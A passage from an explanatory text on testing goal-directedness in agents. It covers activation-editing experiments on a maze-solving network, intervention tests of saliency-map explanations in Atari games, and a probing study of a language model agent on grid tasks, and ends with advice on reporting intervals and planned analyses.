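They then edited the channels by hand. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 numbers to +5.5 often sent the mouse towards the matching part of the maze and past the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the mouse's usual route to the upper right, and the mouse sometimes ignored it. To compare methods, the researchers calculated the average probability per move (a geometric mean) that the mouse would follow the direct route to each square. In 13 × 13 mazes, this was 0.647 for the single edit and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. At 0.647 per move, the mouse would complete a ten-move direct route without deviating only 1.3% of the time. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

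In another experiment, they recorded how the network's activations changed when they added cheese to a maze, then subtracted this difference while the network ran. This made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding the difference instead did not make it more likely to. If the difference represented how much the network "wants" cheese, adding it should probably have had some effect. In many mazes, subtracting it had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so the subtraction may have removed the network's information about where the cheese was rather than its attraction to it. A similar edit for the upper right corner also worked in only one direction. Adding it drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away.

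Behaviour had left open whether such a network might fail to register cheese outside the corner. These results show that this one does register it, because it has channels that track the cheese in other parts of the maze, and changing them often changes the route. Failure to detect the cheese is therefore a poor explanation for the mazes where the network walked away from it. The evidence for the corner goal is less complete, since Mini and colleagues identified no channels that represent the corner.

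#### Testing explanations based on heat maps

Evidence from inside a network can mislead when nobody tests it by intervention. For example, the CoinRun critic's estimates were highest near the wall, while the actor kept running right. Saliency maps cause mistakes more often.

Atrey and colleagues tested explanations based on these heat maps by changing the game and checking whether the map changed accordingly. In Breakout, an agent's map was bright around a tunnel through the bricks, which seemed to support the popular claim that agents aim at tunnels. When they mirrored the bricks to put the tunnel on the other side, the bright area did not follow it, even when they also mirrored the ball and paddle.

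In Amidar, measurements over 1,000 frames didn't support the impression that enemies lit up more often when they were near the player, as though the agent was watching for danger. The researchers also moved enemies closer to the player and farther away, and found almost no relationship between distance and brightness, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.04.

These two tests measured the maps, not the agents' play. They show that the maps are poor evidence for the explanations, but an agent could still avoid enemies without its map showing it. An evaluator has to move the enemies and record what the agent does to find out whether it avoids them. Atrey and colleagues measured both the map and the agent's play in their test with Amidar's displayed score. Changes in the map were only weakly correlated with changes in the reward the agent collected, at most 0.27.

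#### Comparing actions with a decoded map

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines changes to the environment with evidence from inside the agent. The agent, OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B, reads a grid as text and moves one square at a time towards a goal square.

The researchers first mirrored, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes makes the task harder, and the agent's performance showed no statistically significant difference. They then added a useless key. The agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress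 in games.

Next, the researchers trained a small network, called a probe, to predict the contents of each square from the model's activations. The probe got about 70% of squares right and usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. The researchers used its predictions as a rough map of what the model had registered, and checked whether each wrong move would have been right if that map were accurate. On average, this was true of 57.9% of wrong moves. They take this as evidence that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

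That conclusion is plausible, but the figure needs a baseline. In an open grid, two of the four moves often lead towards the goal, so a wrong move may look right on an inaccurate map by chance. Consistent with this, the share was highest in the more open grids and lowest, at 37.4%, in the most maze-like ones. Checking the same moves against maps decoded from other grids would show how much of the effect is due to chance. Overall, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded maps and 86.9% on the true grids, so the decoded maps also explained its moves less well.

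It is also unclear whether the model uses the information that the probe found. Replacing activations in a single layer did not change the model's choices. They changed only when the researchers replaced activations in all layers at once, at particular positions in the text. The evidence that the maze network uses its cheese channels is stronger, because editing even one of them changed the route.

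Much of this approach would work for an agent without language. An evaluator can put a useless object on one of two equal routes, and can train a probe on any network whose activations are available. Mirroring a maze needs more care, because a mouse that has always started in the bottom left would now start in the unfamiliar bottom right. Mirroring also moves cheese from the upper right corner to the upper left, so it tests the mouse's goal as well as its skill. Two parts of the study depend on language. The researchers could compare the language model's behaviour with the goal it was given in words, and could compare its activations before and after it wrote out its reasoning for each move.

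### What a defensible report states

An evaluator's report should make clear how the verdict might be wrong. The table uses the maze network as an example.

| What to state | For the maze network |
|---|---|
| The goals considered, including "something else" | The cheese and the upper right corner; in some mazes the network went to neither |
| The changes made, and which runs the analysis left out | Cheese placed anywhere in new mazes; mazes without a decision square, or with the cheese in its usual region, left out |
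| The competence checks | Still needed: the share of runs that ended at neither target, and whether the network can reach the same squares for another reason |
| The size of each effect, with an interval | Reached the cheese in 71.4% of 5,239 mazes (95% interval 70.2 to 72.6%) |
| The conditions not covered | Mazes with loops, other starting points, other objects in place of the cheese |

A difference that looks large can be smaller than its margin of error, so intervals are needed to interpret it. In the test with two equal routes, the language model picked up the key in 67.3% of about 100 runs, which gives an interval of roughly 58 to 76%. If it would otherwise take each route half the time, the key clearly attracted it. Its success rate was also 4.1 percentage points lower with the key than without it. If the runs are independent, the interval for that difference runs from 16 points lower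 to 8 points higher, so the data don't show that the key lowered the success rate.

The evaluator should also report which analyses they planned in advance. Mini and colleagues tried 11 features of the mazes and based their main result on the three whose effects were most stable. They disclosed this and checked the result on another 10,000 mazes. Without that information, a reader couldn't tell whether the pattern was reliable or just the best of many attempts.

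The wording of the verdict should match the tests. For this network, it could be "In mazes without loops, this network usually goes to cheese that is close to its route, and otherwise tends to head towards the upper right." The report should give the exact version of the network and the random seeds of the test mazes, so that someone with a new candidate goal can rerun the tests.
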